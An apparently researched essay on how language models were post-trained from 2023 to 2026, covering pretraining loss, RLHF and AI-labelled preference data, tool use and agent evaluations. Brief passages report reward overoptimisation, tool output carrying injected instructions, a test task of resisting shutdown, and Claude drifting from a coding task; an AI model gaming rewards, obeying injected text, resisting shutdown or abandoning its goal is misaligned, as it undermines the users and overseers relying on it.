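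The loss of Anthropic's models fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a drop of about a tenth. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed over roughly the same period. Anthropic's then levelled off too, with three Sonnet models in a row at 0.279 up to February 2025. It had fallen to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November.

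The curves for OpenAI and Anthropic both became steeper in 2026. A quirk of OpenAI's codebase could not explain the change in Anthropic's figures, so the renewed progress is probably real. The long flat period looks more specific to OpenAI.

### What people believed in late 2024

The idea that pretraining had plateaued spread in late 2024, when none of these figures were public. It came largely from press reports, collected in Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. Bloomberg reported that an upcoming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, improved on earlier models, but far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

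OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In the loss series, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by about 0.03, less than half the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This fits The Information's report fairly well.

The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed the story about Anthropic, writing that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus, that the model had improved as much as expected for its size, and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to generate training data and for reward modelling for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's prices make this plausible. It charged $75 per million output tokens for the older Claude 3 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it had little reason to sell a large model if it could transfer most of the ability to a smaller one. If SemiAnalysis is right, larger pretraining still improved models, and customers got the benefit through the post-training of a smaller model.

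In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told the NeurIPS conference that pretraining as we know it would end because developers had run out of internet data. People often repeated the remark without its qualification. In *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, a conversation published by Lee, Lambert pointed out that Sutskever had said "as we know it", which refers to the period when developers could scale up quickly on internet text. Sutskever's forecast was about the supply of data, and better algorithms or model-written data could still lower the loss despite a shortage of new text.

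GPT-4.5 was more capable than GPT-4o, but its disappointing reception, reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, seemed to confirm the pessimism about pretraining. People were judging it against reasoning models such as o1, which did better on many tests with a weaker base and had improved much more cheaply. That comparison is a reason to doubt that a bigger base model was worth the money at the time, but it is weak evidence that a lower loss had become useless.

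Google gave the opposite account of its own work a year later. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited better pretraining and post-training, and said the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen. Google has an interest in saying so, and Vinyals gave no figures for training loss.

### Whether a lower loss still helped

Pachocki argues that new abilities have kept appearing as the loss has fallen. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use written-out reasoning well, which led OpenAI to train reasoning models. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76 and began getting groundbreaking results.

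Mowshowitz accepts this history but doubts how much of it was due to lower loss. Post-training, tools and much else improved over the same years, so a new ability could coincide with a lower loss without resulting from it. Applying the same post-training to an older base model would settle the matter, but OpenAI did not run that controlled comparison.

Broader measures of ability do not follow the loss closely either. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. This speedup began while OpenAI's loss was flat. When the loss fell much faster in 2026, the index's growth did not speed up to match.

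METR researchers offered a hypothesis on 5 December to explain the gap between perplexity and capability measures for OpenAI's models, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggested that models may differ in how well they use many output tokens. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a model taking a test can write many tokens before it answers.

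The scale itself is also awkward, because nobody can reduce the loss to zero. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable even to a perfect model:

loss = unpredictability of the text + the model's avoidable error

Only the avoidable part of a model's loss can shrink, and nobody knows how large the unpredictable part is. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell from 0.902 to 0.761. If the unpredictable part is 0.60, this drop removed nearly half of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.30, the drop removed less than a quarter. Pachocki expects small reductions to matter more as the avoidable error approaches zero.

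METR has also estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the 11-week investigation inside the company. Test scores were among the main evidence, so the estimate measures something different from the sevenfold change in OpenAI's loss. METR ruled out an increase in compute as the explanation.

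### Where the compute went

OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to time pressure and competition. Post-training a large new model requires many experiments and good data, both of which take time, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI believes OpenAI therefore put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model.

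Transformer adds that chips were scarce and that reasoning training for a time gave comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. A developer in this position would reduce pretraining even if it worked as well as ever, because the same chips would achieve more on reasoning training. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, expected pretraining to become attractive again once the easy gains from reasoning had run out.

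Compute per model is a poor guide to progress. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan attributes this to algorithms improving so quickly that they now account for most of the growth in ability. Anthropic still needs enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

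SemiAnalysis has estimated how OpenAI and Anthropic, taken together, divided their compute:

| | Early 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67% | 7% |
| Post-training and reinforcement learning | 5% | 55% |
| Everything else | 28% | 38% |

This is a large change in priorities, but it doesn't show that the companies cut pretraining, because total compute may have grown faster than pretraining's share fell. That share fell by a factor of 67/7, or about 9.6, so pretraining compute stayed level if total compute grew by the same factor over the period, or roughly 2.3 times a year. If the total grew 20 times, pretraining compute about doubled, while compute for post-training and reinforcement learning grew 220 times.

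### Which came first

A pretraining plateau probably did not drive developers to RLHF. OpenAI and Anthropic were already training assistants with RLHF in 2022. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a much lower loss than GPT-3.5, so pretraining was still producing large gains while RLHF spread. Few people outside the companies talked of a plateau until late 2024.

OpenAI's staff would have seen sooner that the loss was levelling off, and this may have encouraged the company to spend more on post-training in 2024. But InstructGPT's cost comparison had already given it a good reason to do so.

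The larger growth came after late 2024, mostly in other kinds of reinforcement learning, especially training with verifiable rewards. SemiAnalysis's 55% combines these with RLHF and the rest of post-training, so it doesn't measure how much compute went into learning from human judgements.

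## Collecting human feedback at industrial scale, 2023 and 2024

Few companies have published how much human feedback they collected. *Llama 2* (2023) gives the fullest account from these years, describing how Meta trained the open-weight model family it released under that name in July 2023. Labellers working for outside vendors made 1,418,091 comparisons between pairs of responses for Meta. By Meta's count, Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness had 166,353 comparisons.

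Meta was still getting gains from pretraining at the time, with the largest Llama 2 base model scoring about 5 points higher than its predecessor on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Its reason for putting more of its labelling effort into comparisons was more practical. After paying for 27,540 example responses for supervised fine-tuning, Meta's researchers checked 180 of them against the fine-tuned model's own answers and found that the model's were often as good, so more examples of that quality would have taught it little.

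### Fourteen weeks of comparisons

Each labeller wrote a prompt, read two responses and picked the better one. The responses came from two different versions of the model, to add variety. The labeller also rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The last rating also covered cases where the labeller was unsure.

Meta collected the comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The first had 5,561 and the last had 249,356, because Meta took on more labellers and they got faster with practice. The last three batches made up 45% of the total.

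Meta collected separate data for helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model on each, because detailed instructions for making a bomb could be helpful but unsafe. On the helpfulness test, the helpfulness model predicted 63.2% of labellers' choices and the safety model predicted 56.2%. The gap was smaller on the safety test, where the safety model predicted 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%.

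Those averages hide a large spread. The helpfulness model was right about 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs in which the labeller found one response significantly better, but only 54.7% of the near-ties. Meta argued that the clear cases matter most for improving the policy. It also used the strength of each preference in training, by adding a margin m to the usual loss:

loss = − log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

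The margin was larger for stronger preferences and zero for near-ties. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. In Meta's tests, adding the margin raised average accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score as the reward if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's test data, 89% of the responses with safety scores below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses scored that low.

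### Why each round needs new comparisons

Meta trained five versions of the chat model with RLHF, V1 to V5, and collected new comparisons on the latest version before training the next. This was expensive but hard to avoid, because each round moves the model's responses further from those the reward model was trained on.

Suppose the policy writes ten equally good answers and the reward model overrates one of them, perhaps for a confident tone that was rare in the old comparisons. Picking the highest score selects that answer every time, and training then makes the policy sound more confident, even if the reward model is right about almost everything else. Once labellers compare the new answers, they can mark the confident ones down, and the next reward model can be trained on those corrections.

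According to *Llama 2*, Meta collected the next batch of labels on responses from both the new version and the previous one, so the labels also showed whether the model had improved. Meta also scored the models with a second reward model trained on a wide range of public data. If the main reward model's scores had risen while the second one's fell, that would have suggested overoptimisation. Meta saw no such divergence and suspected that the regular updates had helped prevent it.

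Comparisons got harder as the model improved, because labellers saw more pairs of good answers and marked many more of them as near-ties. If people prefer one kind of answer to another 80% of the time, it takes about 10 judgements to distinguish this from a coin toss at the 95% confidence level, but nearly 400 if they prefer it 55% of the time. Meta asked labellers for harder prompts as the project went on, which allowed the models' answers to differ more. Reward-model accuracy was still rising with more data when collection ended.

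### From rejection sampling to reinforcement learning

Up to V4, Meta used only rejection sampling. This method selects the model's best-scoring answers, as WebGPT's best-of-n did, but then trains the model to imitate them, so the finished model has to answer only once. Meta sampled answers only from the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on the ones it selected.

One round of selection can move a policy only a limited distance from the starting model. With 30 attempts per prompt, the KL divergence is at most about 2.4. WebGPT's reinforcement learning reached about 12, which would take some 440,000 attempts per prompt to match in one round of selection. Another round moves the policy further because it samples from the improved model, as PPO does after every batch.

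After V4, Meta ran PPO on top of the model from rejection sampling. This took 200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each for the largest model, or roughly 18 to 37 hours.

V3, which Meta trained only on answers from V2, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all previous rounds to the training set and reported that this largely solved the problem.

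How much the model gained overall depends on the judge. Llama 2 scored higher than ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3 when Meta's reward models were the judge, but these scores are weak evidence because Meta had trained the model to raise them. With GPT-4 as a more independent judge, the latest version beat ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. Human judges rated the two about level. On about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, they preferred the largest Llama 2 chat model 36% of the time, called 31.5% ties and preferred ChatGPT for the rest. The prompts included no coding or reasoning.

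Safety testing gives another measure of progress. At first, testers each found an average of 1.8 prompts an hour that made the 7-billion-parameter model produce a violation. After several rounds of testing and retraining, the average fell to 0.45. Meta changed the example data, the comparisons and the training method along the way, so neither measure isolates the effect of more human feedback.

### Llama 3 and Tülu 3

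Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, describes the recipes of 2024 as more mature versions of InstructGPT's, with more stages. For example, Meta post-trained its next family of models in six rounds, each with new comparisons and new fine-tuning examples (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons so far, used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, fine-tuned the language model on these and other examples, and then trained it with DPO.

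Meta had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. Because DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, Meta mainly used the newest batches, whose responses were closest to the policy's output at the time.

DPO also needed a correction. Its loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so training can make the chosen response less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. To discourage this, Meta added a term to the loss:

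− 0.2 × log π(chosen)

For some prompts, after choosing the better response, labellers also edited it or told the model how to improve it, which produced a ranking of three responses. Meta discarded comparisons in which the responses were nearly tied. It also removed the margin term from the reward model's loss, because the term helped less as the data grew. General English made up 82% of the comparisons, and the rest covered coding, other languages, and reasoning and tool use.

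Models generated most of the fine-tuning data, including over 2.7 million coding examples, so filtering became a large part of the work. Meta used simple rules to remove excess emojis and exclamation marks and to limit phrases such as "I'm sorry". To select for quality, it kept an example if the reward model scored it in the top quarter or if Llama 3 gave it the highest possible score. The two methods often gave different results, and using both found more of the good examples.

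When Meta kept only coding answers with full marks for correctness and style, benchmark results got worse, because the filter mostly removed difficult problems. Meta then revised some of the answers to the hardest problems until they passed. It also found that training the largest Llama 3 model on its own unchecked coding answers did not help and could even make it worse. Meta solved this by running the code and keeping only the solutions that passed tests.

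*Tulu 3* (2024) describes a recipe in which models did nearly all of the comparing as well. For most prompts, the researchers collected answers from four models and had GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen response, and a randomly picked lower-rated answer became the rejected one. The final datasets drew on 354,192 pairs, well below the roughly one million reported in some summaries.

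| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1,418,091 | Shares by subject, no total | 354,192 |
| Source of responses | Versions of Llama 2 | Versions of Llama 3, some edited | A pool of models, including Tülu 3 |
| Judge | People | People | Mostly GPT-4o |
| Rounds | Five versions | Six | One preference stage |
| Method | Rejection sampling, later with PPO | Rejection sampling and DPO | Length-normalised DPO |

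Length-normalised DPO divides each response's log-probability ratio by the response's length in tokens, which counters people's and models' tendency to favour long answers. In an early comparison it had the highest average score of any method, 57.3, against 55.7 for the model before preference training. With other settings it scored as low as 46.8, so the settings mattered at least as much as the method.

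In the *Tulu 3* experiments, adding new prompts improved the model. Expanding a dataset from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by making more pairs from the same prompts brought no overall gain and slightly hurt some scores. Including the model's own answers in the comparisons helped, in line with Meta's reason for collecting fresh data. Extra preference pairs written for maths and code did not improve either skill.

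### Labels from models

Anthropic had shown in December 2022 that a model could take over part of the labelling. In the first stage of *Constitutional AI*, a model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers under written principles and revised them, and Anthropic fine-tuned a base model on the revisions. In the second stage, a language model compared pairs of responses using one of 16 principles, chosen at random. One principle was to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. Anthropic used the probabilities the model assigned to the two responses as the label, so a label could record a 70% preference for one response instead of only which was better.

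This produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness without any human labels. Anthropic could also change what it was training for by rewriting a principle, without paying people to relabel the data. The resulting model was less harmful than similarly helpful models trained on human labels, and it usually explained its objections instead of giving a stock refusal.

The test somewhat favoured AI labels. Anthropic had told the crowdworkers who judged the final models to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones, but the older human labels came from workers without that instruction, who had often rewarded evasiveness. Models could be overoptimised against AI labels too. After too much training, the model scolded users or reassured them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

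People still wrote the principles and 42,496 of the hostile prompts, made all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons, and judged the results.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made a more direct comparison at Google. They trained small models in the same way on either human labels or labels from a larger model, PaLM 2 L, and asked people to judge the results:

| | AI labels | Human labels |
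|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the fine-tuned baseline | 71% | 73% |
| Same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue preferred to the baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Responses rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant, and people who compared the two trained models directly had no clear favourite. The AI labels did better on harmlessness. Combining both kinds of label for summaries was no better than using human labels alone.

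The AI labels matched human choices on 78% of summary pairs, while people agree with each other an estimated 73% to 77% of the time. But Lee and colleagues calculated the 78% only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident, which makes the AI look better. The order of the answers also influenced the AI labels. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the large model still picked the same position 18% of the time, and the smallest did so 56% of the time, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

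They also tried replacing the reward model with a small labelling model that scored each new response from 1 to 10 during training, which avoided the problem of a reward model going out of date. People preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the same small model's labels were used to train a reward model. The policy can still overoptimise by exploiting mistakes in the labelling model's scores.

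*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats AI feedback as a proxy for the probability that a person would prefer one answer to another. Cheap AI labels ease a shortage, but more labels from the same model will repeat its biases. Later work with AI feedback therefore kept people involved where they could correct the models. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. People checked a small core of pairs with search engines and other tools, and language models used the checked pairs as a guide for labelling more.

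### The people and the bill

Vendors supplied much of the human labour. Anthropic had used the platforms Upwork and MTurk for its earlier comparisons, and hired workers through Surge AI to test its constitutional models. Meta found that the choice of vendor could markedly affect the finished model, so it had to check the data it bought.

Labellers also disagreed, especially about helpfulness. *Llama 2* reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. When three people judged the same pair of responses for helpfulness, agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lowest when the two models were about equally good. Agreement on the safety of Llama 2's responses averaged 0.92.

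As the tasks got harder, companies needed people who knew the subject. Meta's safety testing for Llama 2 already involved more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, law and election fraud, and Meta hired linguists and native speakers for Llama 3. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that by January 2026, AI companies were using firms such as Surge, Mercor and Handshake to hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals, typically for at least three months. These experts design tasks, write solutions and decide how to score answers, as well as grading them.

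Published figures on spending are mostly estimates. Kourabi and Patel put the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, then one of the largest data contractors, at more than $1.4 billion, and believe that Surge was later taking in close to $1 billion a year. Both figures cover many kinds of data work, so neither measures spending on comparisons alone. Kourabi and Patel also report that OpenAI was building its own human data team, partly to avoid paying the contractors' margins.

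Lee and colleagues estimated from 2023 list prices that comparing two summaries cost about $0.67 with a human labeller and $0.06 with GPT-4, excluding the cost of training labellers or setting up the system. At $0.67 each, the comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 would have cost about $950,000. Meta probably paid considerably more, because its labellers also had to write the prompts and hold conversations of about four turns.

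## From answering questions to taking actions, 2023 and 2024

Most of the comparisons used to train Llama 2 and its contemporaries were between replies in a conversation. An agent takes actions and then has to respond to their results. Suppose an assistant can search the user's address book and send email, and the user asks it to invite Anya to coffee next Friday. Its first search times out, and a second search finds two people called Anya.

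| What the assistant has to do | A good attempt | How a base model might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Write a valid tool call | Searches for "Anya" in the format the tool accepts | Adds more requests to the user's message |
| Recover from an error | Tries the search again | Explains what a timeout is |
| Read the result | Notices that there are two Anyas | Makes up a search result with a single address |
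| Ask when unsure | Asks which Anya the user means | Writes the user's answer itself |
| Keep to the goal | Sends an invitation for Friday | Drifts into a general email about coffee |
| Stop | Reports that the email has gone and ends | Invents the user's next request and starts on it |

These failures are invented examples, but each is a plausible continuation of the text so far. An agent's log contains tool results and user messages as well as the agent's own messages, so a model that continues the log may write all three. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander et al., 2023) reports similar failures in real base models, such as repeating the question, making up further questions and giving background instead of an answer.

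In a chat, such a mistake spoils one reply. In a long task it can spoil everything after it. If a task has n steps, and the model gets each one right with probability p and can't recover from a mistake, then

chance of finishing the task = pⁿ

If a task takes 20 steps and any mistake makes it fail, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of its tasks, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82%. Recovering from errors helps so much because one bad step no longer ruins the task.

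### GPT-4 before and after post-training

In March 2024, METR published an experiment that measured how OpenAI's post-training had affected GPT-4's performance as an agent. METR ran the base model, the first release from March 2023 and the June 2023 update in the same simple agent program, which looked for an action in the model's text and ran it in Bash (a command line) or Python. A short prompt explained the situation and the format, and for the base model METR added a demonstration of an agent at work.

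The test had 195 tasks in 12 families. In some, agents had to solve programming puzzles, repair faulty servers, build a small web service, fine-tune an image classifier, or keep a process running while another program tried to shut it down. Others were more like exam questions, with hard science problems and rough numerical estimates. METR gave extra weight to the smallest families, but question answering and reasoning still made up 61% of the total, so the score only partly measures how well agents carry out long sequences of actions.

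Each attempt had a budget of 500,000 tokens, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. The agents' scores had levelled off by that point, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the result.

The base model succeeded on 5±2% of the tasks and the June 2023 version on 30±6% (95% confidence intervals). METR reports a gain of 26 percentage points, presumably calculated from unrounded figures. This was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent program.

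A fairly modest change in a model's behaviour at each step can produce a sixfold rise in finished tasks. Under the formula above, raising the model's reliability per step from 86% to 94% would raise its success rate on a 20-step task from 5% to 30%. These figures aren't estimates for GPT-4, because METR's tasks varied in length and allowed some recovery from mistakes.

METR then tried to improve the agent without changing GPT-4's weights. It switched to OpenAI's chat format, adjusted the prompts, and added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. The most elaborate version also had a reward model, a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4 trained on 8,947 human ratings of individual actions. At every step, GPT-4 proposed eight actions and the program carried out the one the reward model scored highest. WebGPT had selected among finished answers in the same way.

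This version succeeded on 38±6% of the tasks. The 8-point gain was not statistically significant, and it combines the effects of the tools, the prompts and the reward model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the human ratings. Two well-known open-source agent programs, AutoGPT and an implementation of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple program with the same model.

### How far to trust the gap

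The 5% is the least reliable of these numbers. METR spent only a day or two prompting the base model and thought more work would probably have raised its score. The choice of tasks may also have widened the gap. METR picked tasks whose difficulty it expected to be informative for these agents, and it kept some families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one task in them. A set chosen without regard to what GPT-4 could do would probably have included more tasks that every version failed.

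Other limits suggest that the later gain of 8 points underestimates what was possible. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, which offered supervised training but not reinforcement learning. It also didn't try some obvious methods, such as training the model on human demonstrations of the tasks. In its guide to testing autonomous abilities, METR says developers with access to the weights could probably do significantly better.

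The 26 points also can't be credited to RLHF alone, because OpenAI's post-training included supervised fine-tuning and, by June 2023, training to call functions. METR compared only finished versions of GPT-4, so its results don't separate the effects of these stages. Its wider subject was "post-training enhancements", a term Davidson (2023) uses for any technique that improves a model after its initial development, including web browsing, a prompt to think step by step, and an agent program built around the model.

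### Function calling

OpenAI released the June 2023 version of GPT-4 together with a feature that it called function calling. A developer describes each available function to the model, giving its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the company had fine-tuned its models to detect when a request needs a function and to write the arguments in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The email to Anya is based on one of OpenAI's own examples, in which the model turns the request into a call like this:

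send_email(to: string, body: string)

Without a model trained to use a fixed format, developers had to describe a format in the prompt and search the model's text for a match, as METR's simple agent did. A misplaced bracket or an introductory sentence could break the program. Training for a fixed format made such failures rarer, though OpenAI published no failure rates.

OpenAI trained two skills that have to be judged differently. A program can check whether a call fits the function's description, but often only a person can judge whether making the call was a good idea. Answering "What's the weather like in Boston?" clearly requires a weather service, while responding to "I'm thinking of moving to Boston" may not. OpenAI did not disclose whether it trained the model to make these decisions using written examples, human comparisons or something else.

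It also advised developers to have the user confirm any action with real-world effects, such as sending an email or buying something. One reason was that text returned by a tool can contain instructions, and a researcher had already demonstrated that such text could lead a model to take actions nobody had asked for. With the confirmation step, developers did not have to rely on the model to request confirmation when it was needed.

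METR's simple agent did not use the function-calling format, even with the June version of GPT-4, so the format itself did not cause the rise to 30%. Training on function calling may still have taught the model habits that also helped in METR's format.

### How people taught Llama 3 to use tools

Meta published a much fuller account in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which describes training the model to use three main tools: a web search engine, a Python interpreter and the mathematics service Wolfram Alpha. Meta also trained the model to call functions it had never seen, given only a description of them.

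Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to generate the first examples. The models wrote requests that needed a tool, such as questions about recent events, and then wrote the calls. Software ran each call, and the model wrote an answer from the result. Meta discarded about 30% of these single-step examples because the call would not run or the formatting was wrong. It then used the same method to generate examples that needed at least two calls, with written reasoning between them. Fine-tuning on these examples taught the model basic tool use, so human annotators had fewer mistakes to correct.

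The annotators worked one message at a time:

1. The annotator saw two possible next messages for the same conversation. A message could be a tool call or a comment on what a tool had returned.
2. The annotator chose the better message, or edited one of them if both had major problems.
3. The chosen or edited message became part of the conversation.
4. If it was a tool call, software ran it and added the output, which annotators could not rank or edit.
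5. The model proposed two new messages, and the process continued.

As the model improved, annotators moved from single requests to tool use within a longer conversation, and then to data analysis and multi-step tasks. They also covered cases where a tool returned nothing satisfactory, so the data included some practice in recovering from a bad result.

Judging each message makes credit assignment much easier than in WebGPT, where people compared only final answers. A useless search can get a low rating even if the model later finds the right page. But a person comparing two searches has to guess which will turn out better. The annotator also repairs the conversation whenever it goes badly wrong, so the model gets less practice at continuing from its own worst mistakes, which it will have to do when nobody is correcting it.

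Meta used the data in most of its usual training stages but skipped rejection sampling because it did not improve results on tool benchmarks. Meta names this and the message-by-message annotation as the main differences from its general procedure, so it presumably also used the comparisons to train the reward model and in DPO. "Reasoning and tools" accounted for 5.9% of all comparisons but 21.2% of the supervised fine-tuning examples. By that measure, Llama 3 learned tool use more from imitation than from preferences, although human choices and edits shaped some of the text it imitated.

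Meta also had to teach the model when not to use a tool. It added easy maths problems and simple questions with direct answers, while leaving the tools switched on. Without such examples, a model trained mostly on successful tool calls might learn to search the web even for simple sums.

The largest Llama 3 model scored 88.5% on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call unfamiliar functions correctly, compared with 88.3% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On API-Bench, another function-calling test, it scored 35.3%, compared with 60.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human raters preferred Llama 3 to GPT-4o for running code and drawing plots, but not for work on uploaded files. Meta did not report how the same model performed without the annotation, so these results don't show how much the human feedback added.

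### Claude at the screen

All of these tools had an interface made for models. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate ordinary programs through the screen. The developer's software sends Claude a screenshot. Claude works out how many pixels the cursor has to move and replies with an action, such as clicking or typing. The software carries out the action and takes another screenshot.

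Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* gives only a partial account of the training. Counting pixels accurately was critical because Claude otherwise had difficulty giving mouse commands. Anthropic trained Claude on just a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet during training as a safety precaution. The skill carried over to other software faster than the researchers expected. Claude also corrected itself and tried again when it hit an obstacle. Anthropic did not say whether it used demonstrations, human comparisons or automatic checks of the result, so Claude's computer use can't be credited to RLHF in particular.

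On OSWorld, a set of tasks on a real computer desktop, Claude succeeded 14.9% of the time using screenshots alone. The next-best model of the same kind scored 7.7%, and people generally score 70–75%. PPC Land's *Claude introduces computer use capability in public beta* also reports 22.0% in an extended setting. These figures date from the first months in which a leading developer sold this ability, and models have since improved greatly.

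While Anthropic was recording demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another demonstration, it left a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park. It could not yet drag or zoom, and it could miss a notification that appeared between two screenshots. Better perception would fix some of these problems, but leaving the coding task was a failure to keep to the goal.

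Anthropic described computer use as mainly making it easier to apply skills the model already had. The company was making a point about safety, but its description is also a position in a long-running debate about what post-training does.

### Was the ability there already?

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough to teach the format. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, without any reinforcement learning. They ended each message with a special token, from which the model learned when to stop.

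People then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They rated its answer as good or better in 65% of comparisons with an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% with Google's Bard and 43% with GPT-4. The result against the OpenAI model is strong for so little data, but people preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's 57% of the time. The assistants were also built on different base models, so neither result isolates the effect of human feedback.

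For more direct evidence, Lin and colleagues had a tuned chat model write an answer and checked, at every token, what the base model would have written next after the same text. With the smallest Llama 2 model, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The two models differed mostly on words of style and caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", and they differed less later in the answer.

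They also gave base models a 1,011-token prompt with general instructions and three example answers. OpenAI models scored the answers to 1,000 test requests from 1 to 5. The largest Llama 2 base model averaged 4.74 with this prompt and 3.33 with a bare template, while Meta's RLHF-trained chat model scored 4.67. For the smallest Llama 2, the chat model scored higher than the prompted base model, 4.47 to 4.33, so the prompt worked better with a stronger base.

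The token counts are weaker evidence than they look. The base model predicted each token from the text the chat model had already written, so it benefited from the chat model's earlier choices. If it were writing on its own, its text would diverge at the first disagreement. If agreement were 77.7% at each token and independent between tokens, the two models would write the same ten tokens only 8% of the time. A few tokens can also matter far more than the rest. In the email to Anya, a single token may determine whether the model asks a question or sends the message.

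Lin and colleagues themselves wrote that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) object more generally that such work shows that superficial methods can achieve some alignment, but does not show how much of alignment is superficial.

### The evidence against, and a narrower hypothesis

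Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested models on tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the maths copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the answers by LIMA's method, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time, favouring the chat style despite the threefold difference in accuracy. LIMA's own results came from preference tests, so they can't rule out similar gaps in ability.

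Raghavendra and colleagues also found that formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with thousands more. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. They concluded that the hypothesis describes style fairly well but is at best an oversimplification for everything else.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides mean different things by an ability being "in" a model. They propose to measure how much has to be added:

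C(task at score δ, given the model) = length of the shortest program that reaches score δ using the model

The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the model's weights. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that works, but any working program gives an upper limit. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that are very complex on their own need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

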